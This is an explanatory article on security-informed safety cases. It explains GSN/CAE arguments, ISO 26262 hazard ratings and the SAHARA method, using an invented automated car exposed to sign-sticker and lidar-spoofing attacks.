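# Security-informed safety cases: arguing that a system is safe when someone may attack it

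## What is a safety case, and why does an attacker change it?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The organisation that builds or runs the system usually writes the case, and a regulator or independent assessor examines it before the system goes into service. *Security-Informed Safety* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud, 2013) notes that military systems, offshore oil, railways and nuclear plants all need one. *ACCESS* (Wei, Foster and colleagues, 2024) adds aviation and healthcare to the industries where certification increasingly depends on a safety case. It links this trend to a change in regulation, in which authorities that once prescribed features in detail now tend to set a goal and leave the manufacturer to argue that it has met it. Carmakers use safety cases to show compliance with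 ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of vehicle electronics, according to *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (2025).

A safety case is a kind of assurance case, which engineers can build for any property, including security. Safety cases were developed to address accidents, such as those caused by worn parts, programming mistakes or icy roads. In a car that steers and brakes by computer, an attacker can cause the same collisions on purpose. A security-informed safety case takes deliberate attacks into account in its claims, arguments and evidence. The main question is whether an argument built for accidents can be extended to cover attacks.

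### A small argument, written out

Suppose an automated car carries passengers through a city with nobody at the wheel. A camera reads the road signs. Lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, and radar, which uses radio waves instead, detect obstacles. Planning software combines the data from these sensors and sets the speed. If the software cannot continue safely, it brings the car to a stable stop, which engineers call a minimal risk condition. A hazard is a system state that can lead to harm. This car has two: it can fail to stop when it should, and it can brake hard without cause.

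The makers of the invented car could argue for its safety in ordinary prose, but many engineers prefer a diagram. The most common kind is goal structuring notation (GSN), which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines its symbols. A rectangle holds a goal, which is a claim. A parallelogram holds a strategy, the reasoning that links a goal to the smaller goals beneath it. A circle holds a solution, which is a reference to evidence. Context fixes the scope of a claim, and an assumption is a statement that the author deliberately leaves unsupported. A very small argument for the car might run as follows.

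| Element | Content |
|---|---|
| Goal G1 | The car is acceptably safe to carry passengers in the city. |
| Context C1 | City streets with a limit of 50 km/h, by day and by night, without snow or fog |
| Strategy S1 | Argument over each hazard in the hazard analysis |
| Assumption A1 | The hazard analysis has found all credible hazards. |
| Goal G2 | The risk that the car fails to stop is acceptably low. |
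| Goal G3 | The risk that the car brakes hard without cause is acceptably low. |
| Solution Sn1, under G2 | Results of track tests with stop signs and obstacles |
| Solution Sn2, under G2 | Failure-rate analysis of the lidar and the radar |
| Solution Sn3, under G3 | Log of needless braking in road trials |

In the diagram, C1 attaches to G1 and A1 attaches to S1. The author draws G2 and G3 beneath S1 to assert that if both are true, G1 is true. A1 applies to everything below S1, so the author states it only once. The rules forbid loops because a goal must not end up supporting itself. A hollow diamond marks a line of argument that the author has not yet worked out.

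SCSC states that the notation only documents an argument and does not establish its truth. An assessor can use the diagram to find points to challenge, such as whether the test track resembled the city, or who decided that the list of hazards was complete and how. The standard recommends that authors and reviewers argue against the structure as well as for it while they write, approve and maintain it.

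The British firm Adelard developed the claims, arguments, evidence (CAE) notation. Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* matches a GSN goal to a claim, a strategy to an argument and a solution to evidence. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), explanatory context can go into the claim itself, and a claim asserted without justification becomes an assumption.

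### How engineers rate a hazard

In the car industry, G2 and G3 come from the hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), the ISO 26262 method for finding and rating hazards that malfunctions cause. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), the third part of the standard, places the HARA in the concept phase, after the definition of the item under study and before the first concept for making it safe.

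Beckers, Dürrwang and Holling (2016), in *Standard Compliant Hazard and Threat Analysis for the Automotive Domain*, worked through a HARA for an electronic steering column lock, which blocks the steering of a parked car. After describing the lock and its purpose, they used guide-words for the ways a function can go wrong and identified two faults, engaging when it should not and failing to engage. They then paired each fault with a driving situation. A lock that engages while the car is moving takes away the driver's control of the steering. A lock that fails to engage on a parked car makes theft easier, but theft injures nobody, so they left it out of the safety rating.

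For each hazard that remains, engineers estimate severity, exposure and controllability. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). Exposure is how common the driving situation is, from E0 for something as unlikely as an earthquake, through E2 for snow and ice, to E4 for highway driving. Controllability is how well the people involved could still avoid the harm. A radio that suddenly turns loud is C0, and a car that is difficult or impossible to keep in its lane is C3. Engineers then use a table in the standard to convert the three estimates into an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D. When none of the digits is zero, the table is equivalent to adding them: 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower requires only ordinary quality management. Beckers and his co-authors rated the loss of steering control S3, E4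 and C3, which gives ASIL D, the most demanding level. They turned the hazard into a safety goal, to prevent locking, and the ASIL D rating applies to that goal and carries over into the design.

A single component can have several ratings because each rating applies to a hazard in a particular situation. Schrade, in a dissertation on electromechanical brakes, concludes from a HARA that such a system must guarantee low decelerations at ASIL D, whereas high decelerations generally fall at lower levels. The likely reason is exposure, since drivers brake gently on every trip and hard only occasionally. In the invented car, nobody on board can correct a fault, so the makers would have little ground for a controllability rating better than C3 on either hazard.

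### Accidental and deliberate causes

The HARA, and the safety case built on it, rest on the assumption that the causes of harm are accidental and fairly stable, and that no one is searching for weak spots. ISO 26262 covers random hardware failures and systematic failures. Engineers can estimate how often random hardware failures, such as cracked solder joints, occur by looking at parts already in service. A systematic failure, such as one caused by a software mistake, has no failure rate of its own because it happens whenever the triggering conditions do, so the standard requires more rigorous development as the ASIL rises. Exposure estimates rely on the share of driving that takes place on ice or on highways staying much the same from year to year.

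A threat is a possible deliberate act that could cause harm through the system. Bloomfield and colleagues write that considering threats leaves the hazards in a safety case the same, but may change how likely engineers judge a hazard is to lead to an accident, because they can no longer assume a "benevolent threat model".

An example with invented figures shows how large the change can be. Suppose a certain pattern of dirt makes the automated car's camera misread a stop sign nine times in ten, and chance produces this pattern on one sign in a million. The probability of a misreading at any one sign is then 0.000001 × 0.9, or about one in 1.1 million. A car that passes fifty stop signs a day would meet a sign with this pattern about once in 55 years. Now suppose somebody finds the pattern, prints it and fixes it to a sign. The first factor becomes 1 at that sign, and nine in ten of the cars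 that pass it and run the same software will misread it. The camera is no worse than before, but the attacker has chosen the rare condition and can also choose the junction and the hour, so neither the failure estimate nor the exposure estimate still holds.

A worked analysis of the steering lock shows the same split. After the HARA, Beckers and colleagues identified five threats to the lock, which reached it through the diagnostic socket, the navigation unit, a phone connection and the entertainment system. All five led to the hazard that the HARA had already found, loss of steering control at S3, E4 and C3. The threats differed in likelihood, which the analysis based largely on who could carry out the attack: "certain" if an owner or a beginner could do it, "possible" if it took a tuner or a thief, and "unlikely" if it took an insider. The paper's conversion table pairs exposure class E4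 with "certain", yet three of the five threats received a lower value, although all were at E4. The ratings are more sensible than the table, because how often a car is on the highway has very little to do with how likely someone is to attack it there.

Attackers also adapt, whereas a faulty component does not. An attacker who learns of a new protection can look for a way around it, and an attack that was unknown last year may be easy to copy this year. A record of past attacks is therefore a weaker guide to the future than a record of past failures. Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish resilience to the threats and events that designers planned for from resilience to those they dismissed as incredible or never thought of. In their view, traditional safety methods address the first kind.

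A single deliberate act can also compromise several protections at once, including ones that a safety case treats as independent. Menon and Vidalis give the example of a security breach that removes the separation between safety-critical code and the rest of the code. Safety engineers have long considered common causes of failure, such as a power cut that disables two sensors together, and the 2018 edition of ISO 26262 added guidance on dependent failures. But attacks are harder to list in advance than causes such as power, heat and vibration, because an attacker has many more options and a reason to look for one the analyst missed.

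Accident rates also drift as traffic changes and as manufacturers send new software to cars already on the road. The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 refers to cybersecurity, but it still covers only hazards from malfunctioning behaviour. It leaves out a system's nominal performance, which is how well the system does its job when nothing in it has failed.

### Two attacks on the invented car

That exclusion matters for the invented car, because neither of the attacks on it breaks anything. In one, somebody aims laser pulses at the lidar from the roadside. The lidar mistakes them for its own returning light, so it records points where nothing stands or loses points that belong to a real obstacle. False points can make the car brake hard in moving traffic, and missing points can leave it driving towards a stationary lorry, unless the radar detects the lorry and the planning software gives the radar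 enough weight. In the other, somebody puts a sticker on a stop sign. A person still sees a stop sign, but the camera's software classifies it as something else, and the car drives into the junction.

The laser attack is sensor spoofing, which means sending a sensor a false physical signal so that it reports something that is not there or misses something that is. The sticker turns the sign into an adversarial input, an input designed to make a machine-learning model produce a wrong output. Both are physical perception attacks because they act through the physical scene and leave the vehicle's computers untouched, so an intrusion detection system on the car's network would not detect them. Carmakers look for threats with a threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), the method in the vehicle cybersecurity standard ISO/SAE 21434.

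An attacker who does break into the computers can cause the same two hazards in another way. Guidance from the University of York describes a vehicle in which falsified data reaching the planner could make the vehicle hit obstacles that its lidar had correctly detected, or trigger the emergency brake when the attacker chose. The guidance adds that the middle of a traffic junction could be a hazardous place to stop, which also applies to the invented car because its last resort is to stop.

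The car's makers could respond with a separate security case, which is an assurance case whose claims are about resistance to deliberate attack. It might argue that outsiders cannot alter the car's software or internal messages. That argument could be sound without addressing the sticker on the sign. Bloomfield and colleagues broadly describe safety as protecting the environment from the system, and security as protecting the system from the environment. In a physical perception attack, the environment misleads the system and the system then harms people, so the attack concerns both disciplines and each may assume the other has dealt with it.

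The two attacks leave the upper part of the car's small argument largely intact. G1 to G3 are still the right claims, and A1 still holds because failing to stop and braking without cause were already on the list of hazards. The attacks weaken the solutions. The track tests used clean signs, the failure-rate analysis counted components that wear out, and the log of needless braking came from trials in which nobody was trying to provoke it. An assessor could accept all three as honest and competent work and still not know how the car behaves at a sign with a sticker on it.

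Adding a branch for attacks to a safety case is easy in GSN, which can represent arguments on any subject and whose standard uses both safety and security arguments as examples. It is less clear what evidence would support that branch. Road trials sample ordinary driving, but no trial samples attacks that nobody has planned yet. Official advice has moved ahead of the method. NPSA's *Security-informed safety* (2023), a web page of Britain's National Protective Security Authority, calls a safety case "incomplete and unconvincing" if it does not consider the impact of security. SCSC's *Security Informed Safety* (2025) noted that there were principles for combining the two disciplines and standards requiring them to interact, but little guidance on how to structure the joint argument.

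## Which claims in a safety case change once security is considered?

The sticker and the laser weakened the evidence in the automated car's safety case but left its upper claims unchanged. That case is tiny, and a real one also makes claims about suppliers, settings, staff and the years after delivery. In a 2013 paper subtitled "If It's Not Secure, It's Not Safe", Bloomfield and colleagues went through a fuller outline claim by claim to see what an attacker would change.

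The phrase caught on as a slogan, although Bloomfield's team attributed the thought to unnamed stakeholders in their abstract. StJohn-Green (2019), in *If It Is Not Secure, It Is Not Safe*, credited it to the team and added that people still did not fully appreciate its significance six years later. Adelard (2019) put it on a workshop slide headed "Slogan", and NPSA repeats it in its advice to industry. The paper's system-and-environment contrast between safety and security was also in circulation by 2012, when Controls, Drives & Automation's *Safety & Security* reported it from Tony Bull, a speaker at a London conference on the cyber security of transport.

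The slogan is too strong if read literally. A hospital pump whose maintenance log anyone can read is insecure, but the leak may never hurt a patient. In the body of the 2013 paper, Bloomfield and colleagues are more careful, dividing the claim "System is safe and secure" into security-only issues, safety-only issues, and issues that concern both disciplines. Engineers building the case must decide where each issue belongs. For the automated car, theft of customers' payment details would be a security-only issue, a worn brake disc would be a safety-only issue, and forged obstacle data would concern both.

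An issue can also change groups. Corrupted messages between the lidar and the planning software look like a safety-only issue if electrical noise is the only cause considered. A simple checksum catches most random corruption, but not a false message from an attacker who can compute a valid checksum for it. In *Methodology for a Security Audit of ERTMS*, Stroud and Gashi (2012) asked whether the safeguards on each input channel in the European train control specifications would withstand deliberate attacks as well as random failures.

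### The device case, claim by claim

The 2013 example is a skeleton case, in CAE notation, for a device such as a smart sensor or a medical infusion pump. Its top claim is that the deployed device delivers its service "OK", meaning that it does its job, people can operate it, and it is safe. The case splits this claim into two, that the device is OK at the start and that it will stay OK.

The first branch covers the device from use back to manufacture. The device in use is OK if the purchased device was OK, it is properly configured and its users are adequately trained. The purchased device is OK if an evaluated sample was OK and the supply chain delivers devices equivalent to that sample. The sample is OK if it has the required safety properties, its makers have dealt with vulnerabilities and hazards, and its design is sound. The second branch is the claim that the device, or a larger system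 around it, will detect later events such as component failures and respond to them.

| Claim | Effect of security | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| C0 Deployed device delivers service OK | Needs new claims | Explicit threat model; claims about resilience, confidentiality and not helping attacks |
| C11 OK initially | Stays as worded | Changes come in the claims beneath it |
| C12 OK in future | Widens | Malicious events as well as benign ones |
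| C21 Configured device OK | Stays as worded | More independent checks; tighter access to configuration tools |
| C22 Training OK | Stays as worded | Security awareness; new ways of using the device |
| C31 Purchased device OK | Stays as worded | Changes come in the claims beneath it |
| C41 Evaluated device OK | Stays as worded | Changes come in the claims beneath it |
| C42 Supply chain delivers equivalent device | Stays as worded | Much closer scrutiny |
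| C51 Safety properties satisfied | Widens | Security properties, including confidentiality |
| C52 Vulnerabilities and hazards addressed | Widens, with new sub-claims | Threats sorted by life-cycle stage and by organisation as well as by product |
| C53 Design OK | Widens | Risks from supply, configuration, user interaction, use and storage; added security controls |

At the top level, safety cases often leave the environment implicit. A security-informed case has to state who the attackers might be, what resources they have, and which outside protections it assumes, such as a guarded perimeter. The context in the automated car's case mentions a speed limit, daylight, darkness, snow and fog, but no attackers. Its makers could add that strangers may alter road signs or aim lasers from the pavement but cannot enter the depot where the cars park overnight. An assessor could then dispute the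 assumption about the depot.

The paper treats integrity and availability, two of the three classical security attributes, as already part of a safety case. It adds confidentiality for two reasons. Some information, such as a control algorithm, is valuable in itself. Other information, such as details of the product or of the tools that built it, could help someone prepare an attack. The paper therefore proposes one claim that the system protects valuable information and another that it does not leak anything that unacceptably raises the risk of a successful attack. Only the second claim has an obvious link to injury. The first is a security-only issue, and it fits under the top claim because "service OK" covers more than safety.

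The revised diagram also contains a claim that the service does not facilitate attacks on itself or on others. An infusion pump could deliver every dose correctly while an intruder used it as a base for attacking the hospital's network, and this would not contradict any claim in the original case.

The claim about the future changes because protections weaken as attackers gain skill and technology advances, which may shorten the working life of installed equipment. Peter Bishop (2016), also of Adelard, made the same point on a mailing list for safety engineers, in *Does "reliable" mean "safe" and or "secure" or neither?* He wrote that one could assess, verify and approve an older system and then leave it alone unless something forced a change, but that assuring security is "no longer a one-off".

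For lower-level claims, the trustworthiness of the supporting evidence matters more than the wording. Safety standards already ask developers to justify their software tools. When attacks are considered, developers must also allow for a tool that has been rigged to insert malicious code or leave a defect unreported. The authors suggest mapping claims and evidence to the organisations responsible for them, so that a reader can see whose honesty each part depends on. They also expect it to be hard to show that security risks are as low as reasonably practicable, the usual British test for the risk that remains. They do not say why, but the test weighs the cost of a measure against the risk it removes, and the risk from an attacker has no stable value.

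To support the new claims, the authors use catalogues of security controls, which are technical or organisational protective measures. For the claim about configuration, they select separation of duties, least privilege, control over configuration changes and other entries from a catalogue by NIST, the American standards institute. Mapping the claim to these controls shows compliance and suggests an argument, but each entry names only a type of measure, so the case still needs evidence that the measure works on the device in question.

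The accompanying risk assessment starts from any existing safety analysis and has eight steps, which analysts carry out while the safety case is being developed. They fix the scope, identify threats, and refine their models of the system to suit those threats. They do a preliminary analysis, develop specific attack scenarios, and rank them, paying attention to large consequences and to differences from the existing system. They then review the defences and the threat assumptions, and report to stakeholders.

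Bloomfield and colleagues conclude that a significant portion of a case must address security explicitly, and the table supports this for the outline it covers. However, this is only one outline, and the people who drew it up also judged what would change. Several claims keep their wording but need new evidence, so a maker who compared only the text of the two cases would underestimate the work.

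### Planning for threats outside the plan

A system's design basis threats are the attacks it must be designed to withstand. The 2013 paper calls resilience to these threats Type 1 and resilience to all other threats Type 2. Ordinary engineering terms such as fault tolerance and robustness already cover Type 1.

The two types of threat support different claims. For a design basis threat, the car's makers can try to show that the car still stops at the sign. They can hardly claim to prevent a threat that nobody foresaw, but they can claim that they would notice misread signs across the fleet, withdraw the cars and restore a safe version. The authors therefore propose putting an explicit claim about resilience (the ability to adapt and recover) near the top of the case.

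Bloomfield and colleagues also noted in a 2016 article that many railway systems and power plants stop when something goes wrong, which protects people from accidents but makes it relatively easy for an attacker to deny service. They cite the attack on Ukrainian power distributors in December 2015, which disconnected 30 substations and cut off about 80,000 customers. The attackers combined malware with direct intrusion and also jammed the companies' telephone systems, so they attacked the response as well as the grid.

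### A smart device in a nuclear plant

The 2013 example is generic. In 2017 Bloomfield and colleagues asked the same questions about smart devices in nuclear plants, such as radiation monitors, relays and turbine governors. Each device contains a microprocessor that plant staff can configure to a limited degree but cannot reprogram. British assessors already examine the devices' behaviour, search their code for weaknesses and audit their suppliers. The paper discusses how those activities would have to change, but it does not work through the assessment of a particular device.

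Its most concrete proposal is a scale of attackers, which the same group had used for British railway signalling.

| Level | Attacker |
|---|---|
| A | Someone without access to the system, such as an unskilled person running programs that others wrote |
| B | Someone with physical access, such as an engineer who connects a maintenance console without authorisation |
| C | Someone with basic security knowledge, standard tools for the field and public information |
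| D | An expert with proprietary information, equipment for trials and influence over knowledgeable insiders |
| E | An expert who can also build new tools and large test beds, and coordinate several attacks |

*The risk assessment of ERTMS-based railway systems from a cyber security perspective* (Bloomfield, Bendele and colleagues, 2016) notes that usually only nation states have level E capabilities. Both studies leave it to government agencies to judge which attackers are likely to appear. The engineers can therefore support a conditional claim, for instance that nobody below level D can make the device give a false reading. A claim about a relay's failure rate differs because it already includes how often the cause occurs.

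The scale fits the altered stop sign badly because finding a pattern that fools the camera may take an expert, but sticking a printed copy on a sign takes no skill and no access to the car. The same attack might start at level D and fall to level A once somebody publishes the pattern.

The nuclear study adds detail to the supply chain claim. A device that arrives at the plant may differ from the one that assessors tested, so the study suggests buying devices anonymously or introducing randomness into procurement, so that suppliers do not know where a unit will go. Assessors could test the units that the plant will install, which would require cheaper and more repeatable tests. Digital signatures could show whether someone had replaced the code on the way. The study also notes that knowing how assessors examined a device could help a capable attacker, so parts of the safety assessment may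 need protection. That could make it harder for other people to check the reasoning, which is the purpose of a safety case.

Keeping a system secure over time is a harder problem, because a sound protection can weaken over the years as researchers find ways to break it. The paper gives the example of cryptographic hash functions, which produce short fingerprints of data. A nuclear safety system may have a design life of decades. Replacing a device can be difficult because of where it is in the plant, and each software update brings its own safety risk. Some devices also depend on third-party software that its makers no longer support. The paper suggests staged maintenance and a mixture of different devices, so that one newly found weakness does not affect them all. It acknowledges that the present approach to justifying safety may be too slow for security.

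### A gateway on an aircraft

A nuclear instrument has a narrow job, so assessors can focus most of the argument on the device itself. An aircraft carries many applications that exchange data, and some of them matter much more for safety than others. *Investigation into a Layered Approach to Architecting Security-Informed Safety Cases* (Netkachova, Müller and colleagues, 2015) examines a software gateway that filters traffic between two groups of such applications with different security levels. The gateway runs on PikeOS, an operating system that keeps programs in separate partitions and lets them communicate only through permitted channels.

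They wrote the case in three layers. The top layer, L0, covers policy and requirements, L1 the architecture and L2 the implementation. Netkachova, Müller and colleagues (2015), in *Security-Informed Safety Case Approach to Analysing MILS Systems*, an earlier paper on the same gateway, trace one requirement through them:

1. At L0, a system-wide security policy must control all communication between domains of different security levels.
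2. At L1, this becomes a claim about components, that all such communication goes through the gateway.
3. At L2, the claim rests on ten detailed ones. Among them are that the configuration file contains no error that would let partitions bypass the gateway, that nobody has maliciously modified the program files during or after their production, and that PikeOS enforces the settings correctly.

The layers help because a failure in the bottom layer can defeat a sound policy in the top one. For example, the gateway might filter perfectly, but a mistake in one file could open a path around it. The system integrator, the engineer who assembles the software, supplies that file, so part of the safety claim depends on their competence.

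Another finding at L0 was that no single fixed policy would suit every situation. Under a severe threat, the system might isolate the applications that matter most for safety. In an operational emergency, the pilots might need messages from trusted people outside, and the policy would have to let those messages through.

The L1 analysis used a security-informed Hazop, in which analysts apply guide-words such as "more" or "other than" to a function, then identify what could cause each deviation and what would follow. For connecting to the gateway, "more" meant a flood of messages from a faulty or compromised application, causing denial of service, and "other than" meant an application connecting to an impostor. The analysis also included STRIDE, a checklist of six threat types, and a review of which components trust which others.

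Netkachova and colleagues report that analysing the architecture alone was not enough and that they also had to analyse the requirements. They acknowledge that they have not shown that the set of claims is complete, or that the properties of PikeOS and the gateway together satisfy the top claim. Showing either would require a more formal account of what the claims mean. The study shows how to organise a security-informed case, but its fragments are specific to the gateway and are not yet reusable patterns.

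### Do the hazards stay the same?

The 2013 paper's thesis is that security leaves the hazards unchanged and alters only how likely they are to lead to an accident. If this held in general, it would save carmakers a great deal of work, because they could keep their hazard lists and revise only the likelihoods.

The group's other writings fit this thesis poorly. A year earlier Stroud, who also co-wrote the 2013 paper, had written with Gashi that a security review of train control needs "a rather different set of potential threats and undesirable consequences". Their list begins with collisions and derailments, then adds widespread disruption, an emergency stop after which passengers panic and climb down onto the track, a train held indefinitely in a tunnel, and a leak of the movements of important people. In the 2013 paper itself, the table entry on confidentiality calls for a claim that the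 design minimises "these new hazards". The two gateway papers call for a broader set of potential hazards, threats and vulnerabilities, while the corresponding sentence in the 2013 paper mentions only threats and vulnerabilities. None of the papers explains the difference.

A hazard that only an attacker could create would have to be a system state that no fault, mistake or coincidence could produce, not just a known hazard with an unfamiliar cause.

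Security is likely to change claims that dismiss unusual combinations of failures. StJohn-Green describes pumps that are commanded to set up oscillations while the sensors also misread. A conventional analysis would probably leave this out because it treats the failures as independent and their coincidence as negligible. *Cybersecurity in the Safety Life-cycle* (2015) argues that this assumption fails because an attacker might be able to produce any desired pattern of unlikely events. The combination could in principle also occur by chance, so the hazard was always possible, but the analysts had discarded it.

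An attacker can also add abilities to a system. StJohn-Green's example is a small device, plugged into a control system, that opens a wireless connection to the outside world. A pump that responds to an attacker's radio commands is in a state its designers never provided for. But the patient is still harmed by getting too much or too little of a drug, which any competent hazard list for a pump already includes.

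The leak is a better counterexample. Suppose the automated car reveals where a passenger is, and a violent former partner uses the information to find her. An ordinary programming mistake could cause the leak without any attacker. But the leak injures nobody unless someone uses it to do harm, so an analyst who considers only accidents has no reason to list it. Security adds a hazard here because the malicious act comes between the system's state and the harm.

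One possible reply is that safety, as the paper defines it, concerns what the system does to its environment, and that the leak is a security-only issue. This fits the paper's three groups, but it makes the thesis true by definition and leaves the passenger's injury outside the safety case. A more persuasive reply is that the paper discusses a device with few outputs. Whatever the cause, an infusion pump can only deliver too much, too little or nothing, or deliver at the wrong time, and a good accident analysis will have found all of these. This reply is much weaker for a car in traffic or a national railway.

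They could also reasonably say that additions to a list show only that the original was incomplete, since passengers might climb onto the track after a power cut as well as after an attack. The 2016 railway study similarly says that a fault which could cause an accident belongs in both the safety and the security analysis, whatever its cause. But this defence gives engineers no reason to trust a list they drew up with only accidents in mind.

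The thesis is also too narrow about likelihood. Risk depends on how often a hazard arises, how likely it is to lead to an accident, and how bad the accident is. The 2013 sentence mentions only the second factor. Somebody who puts a sticker on a stop sign makes the hazard arise more often and, by choosing a busy junction, also makes it more likely to lead to an accident. The severity can also change when the same weakness exists in many places. In the railway study, the authors think a single attack could cause an accident with 100 or more deaths and that several attacks together could kill several hundred people, although they expect operators to shut the network down after multiple accidents. They estimate that a physical attack would disrupt part of the network for about a week, while a weakness common to many signalling systems could disrupt the whole country for several weeks.

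For the automated car, considering attacks calls into question the assumption that the hazard analysis has found all credible hazards, because "credible" meant credible as an accident. A new search that includes attacks might add hazards such as many cars braking at the same moment, or the car stopping where an attacker wants it to. The University of York guidance describes such a search on an autonomous test vehicle, in which analysts ran a Hazop with malicious acts among the possible causes. The number of added hazards will vary with the system. One published count comes from SAHARA, a method that rates attacks alongside hazards.

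## How does SAHARA rate attacks alongside hazards?

SAHARA keeps the ordinary HARA and adds a rated list of attacks. Engineers at Graz University of Technology and the Austrian vehicle engineering company AVL developed it. Macher, Sporer and colleagues (2015), in *SAHARA*, argue that once cars exchange data with each other and with the roadside, nobody can assume that safety systems are immune to security risks. Macher, Armengaud and colleagues (2016), in *Threat and Risk Assessment Methodologies in the Automotive Domain*, write that networks and online updates expose whole fleets to automated remote attacks, whereas carmakers had thought of attacks as mechanical and aimed at one vehicle, such as a forced door lock.

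Kemmann and Trapp's *SAHARA* is an unrelated method with the same name. They proposed a more systematic way to do ordinary hazard analysis, arguing that manufacturers all face the same hazards and should assess them alike.

### From the hazard list to the threat list

Chockalingam, Hadžiosmanović and colleagues (2017), in *Integrated Safety and Security Risk Assessment Methods*, reviewed seven methods that combine the two disciplines. They break the method of Macher and colleagues into five steps:

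1. Engineers carry out a normal HARA. Each hazard gets an ASIL, a safety goal and a safe state, which is the condition the system should enter if something goes wrong.
2. They list the ways in which somebody could attack the same system, using STRIDE.
3. They rate each threat on the resources an attacker needs (R), the know-how an attacker needs (K) and the criticality of the threat (T).
4. They combine R, K and T into a security level, abbreviated SecL.
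5. They pass every threat with T above 2 to the safety engineers, because it may violate a safety goal.

*Systematic Pattern Approach for Safety and Security Co-engineering in the Automotive Domain* (Amorim, Martin, Macher and colleagues, 2017) applies a HARA to the battery management system of a hybrid car while it charges. If the system misjudges how full the battery is, the charger may keep supplying energy, and an overcharged battery can explode. The paper rates this hazard S3, E4 and C2, which gives ASIL C. The safety goal is to estimate the charge correctly, and the safe state is to disconnect the battery and alert the driver. The paper then follows a different workflow, but SAHARA starts from HARA results of this kind. Because the system communicates with an external charging unit, the next step would be to ask who could falsify that exchange.

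Analysts use STRIDE to structure this search. According to *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023), they first identify the system's components, the data flows between them and the trust boundaries, where data passes from a less trusted part to a more trusted one. They then go through STRIDE's six categories. For the invented automated car, the list might begin like this.

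| Threat type | Property it violates | Example in the car |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authenticity | The planning software accepts obstacle data from a sender posing as the lidar. |
| Tampering | Integrity | Somebody alters the stored speed limits. |
| Repudiation | Accountability | A technician changes a setting and can later deny it. |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | An outsider learns where a passenger is. |
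| Denial of service | Availability | A flood of messages delays the command to brake. |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | An entertainment program gains the right to send braking commands. |

SAHARA uses STRIDE, which covers many specific attacks with a few generic ones. This suits the early design phase, when engineers know which components will exchange data but have not decided how. The automotive scheme HEAVENS also uses STRIDE, whereas the older EVITA scheme has analysts specify each attack.

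### Three ratings and one level

Chockalingam and colleagues describe the security half of SAHARA as a variation of the HARA. Both combine three estimates into one level. T corresponds roughly to severity. R and K stand in for likelihood, since fewer people can carry out an attack that takes a laboratory and years of training. Unlike a high exposure or controllability rating, a high R or K makes a threat less pressing. Macher and colleagues use the SAHARA level to decide how many countermeasures a threat needs.

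R and K measure how difficult an attack is, which is only part of how likely it is. They leave out whether anybody wants to carry out the attack, what they would gain and how easily the police could catch them, so an easy attack with no reward may be rarer than a hard one that rewards the attacker.

Suppose the car's makers grade threats on a simplified scale. The grades and formula below are invented for illustration and are not SAHARA's published values.

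| Grade | Resources (R) | Know-how (K) | Criticality (T) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everyday items | Ability to follow instructions | No harm |
| 1 | Equipment on general sale | Technical training | Nuisance |
| 2 | Purpose-built equipment | Research-level expertise | Loss of money, service or privacy |
| 3 | (not used) | (not used) | Possible injury or death |

In SAHARA, a threat rated T0 has level 0. Any other threat has the level T + (2 − R) + (2 − K), so the highest possible level is 7. Both attacks on the car can kill, so both are rated T3. R and K depend on what is available to an attacker at the time.

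| Attack | R | K | T | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sticker, when only researchers can find a working pattern | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Sticker, after somebody publishes the pattern | 0 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Laser, with purpose-built equipment | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Laser, when suitable equipment is on general sale | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Laser, when a ready-made device is on sale with instructions | 1 | 0 | 3 | 6 |

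Cheaper equipment raises the laser attack's rating by one level. If the equipment also replaces the operator's skill, the rating rises by two more levels, so a lower price matters less here than building the skill into a product. The sticker attack's rating rises by three levels when somebody publishes the pattern, even though the car has not changed.

The makers also have to decide whose resources and know-how they are rating, and the rating should reflect the easiest route open to anyone. *Open Problems when Mapping Automotive* adds the owner to the list of possible attackers, because an owner who wants to modify a car has physical access and unlimited time. It also points out that a way into one vehicle may work on every vehicle of that model or from that manufacturer. R, K and T don't rate this separately, so on the makers' scale a sticker that fools one car gets the same T3 as a sticker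 that fools a whole fleet.

### Which threats go back to the safety engineers

The rule in step 5 uses only T. A threat that could kill goes to the safety engineers whatever its security level, even if it takes a national laboratory to carry out. The HARA treats faults the same way, because an ASIL depends on the driving situation and the possible harm, not on how often the component fails. After considering the consequence, engineers deal with the probability of the cause separately.

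For the invented car, both attacks go back to the hazard analysis, where they add causes to the two hazards already on the list and leave the ASILs unchanged. A falsified charge reading would likewise add a cause to the battery system's overcharging hazard without changing the ASIL C rating that the engineers had already given it.

The list of hazards grows only when an attack leads to a state that the HARA had not considered, such as every car in the fleet braking at once. Counting these additions gives a rough measure of what the accident-only analysis missed, but the count depends heavily on how the HARA was done. A hurried HARA leaves more hazards to be found in the threat analysis, and analysts who divide hazards finely count more. If the people who devised a method also choose the system and do the ratings, their count shows that the method can find missed hazards but gives little idea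 of how many it would find elsewhere.

A fixed cut-off also excludes some threats that matter. Leaking a passenger's location could lead a violent former partner to her, but SAHARA's scale treats the leak as a loss of privacy and rates it T2, so it never reaches the safety engineers. To pass it on, the security analyst would have to think of the former partner, and the method doesn't prompt the analyst to do that.

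SAHARA can miss combinations of attacks in the same way. Suppose an attacker can disable the radar, and the car responds by slowing down. By itself this is a nuisance and gets T1. But the radar also protects the car when a laser hides a stationary lorry from the lidar, so the two attacks together are far more dangerous than the radar attack's T1 rating suggests. Kemmann's (2015) thesis *SAHARA*, on the other method of that name, found a similar gap in ordinary hazard analysis, where the safety goals are insufficient if engineers do not consider several failures at once.

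Descriptions of the method differ on how closely it joins the safety and security analyses. Chockalingam and colleagues class it as sequential because threats are considered after the safety assessment. Amorim and colleagues say it combines the two analyses in parallel. In the five steps, threats go to the safety engineers, but the safety engineers' decisions don't go back to the security analysts. Yet a safe state can be useful to an attacker. Someone who makes the battery monitor report a fault could disconnect the battery, and someone who triggers the automated car's minimal risk condition could choose where it stops.

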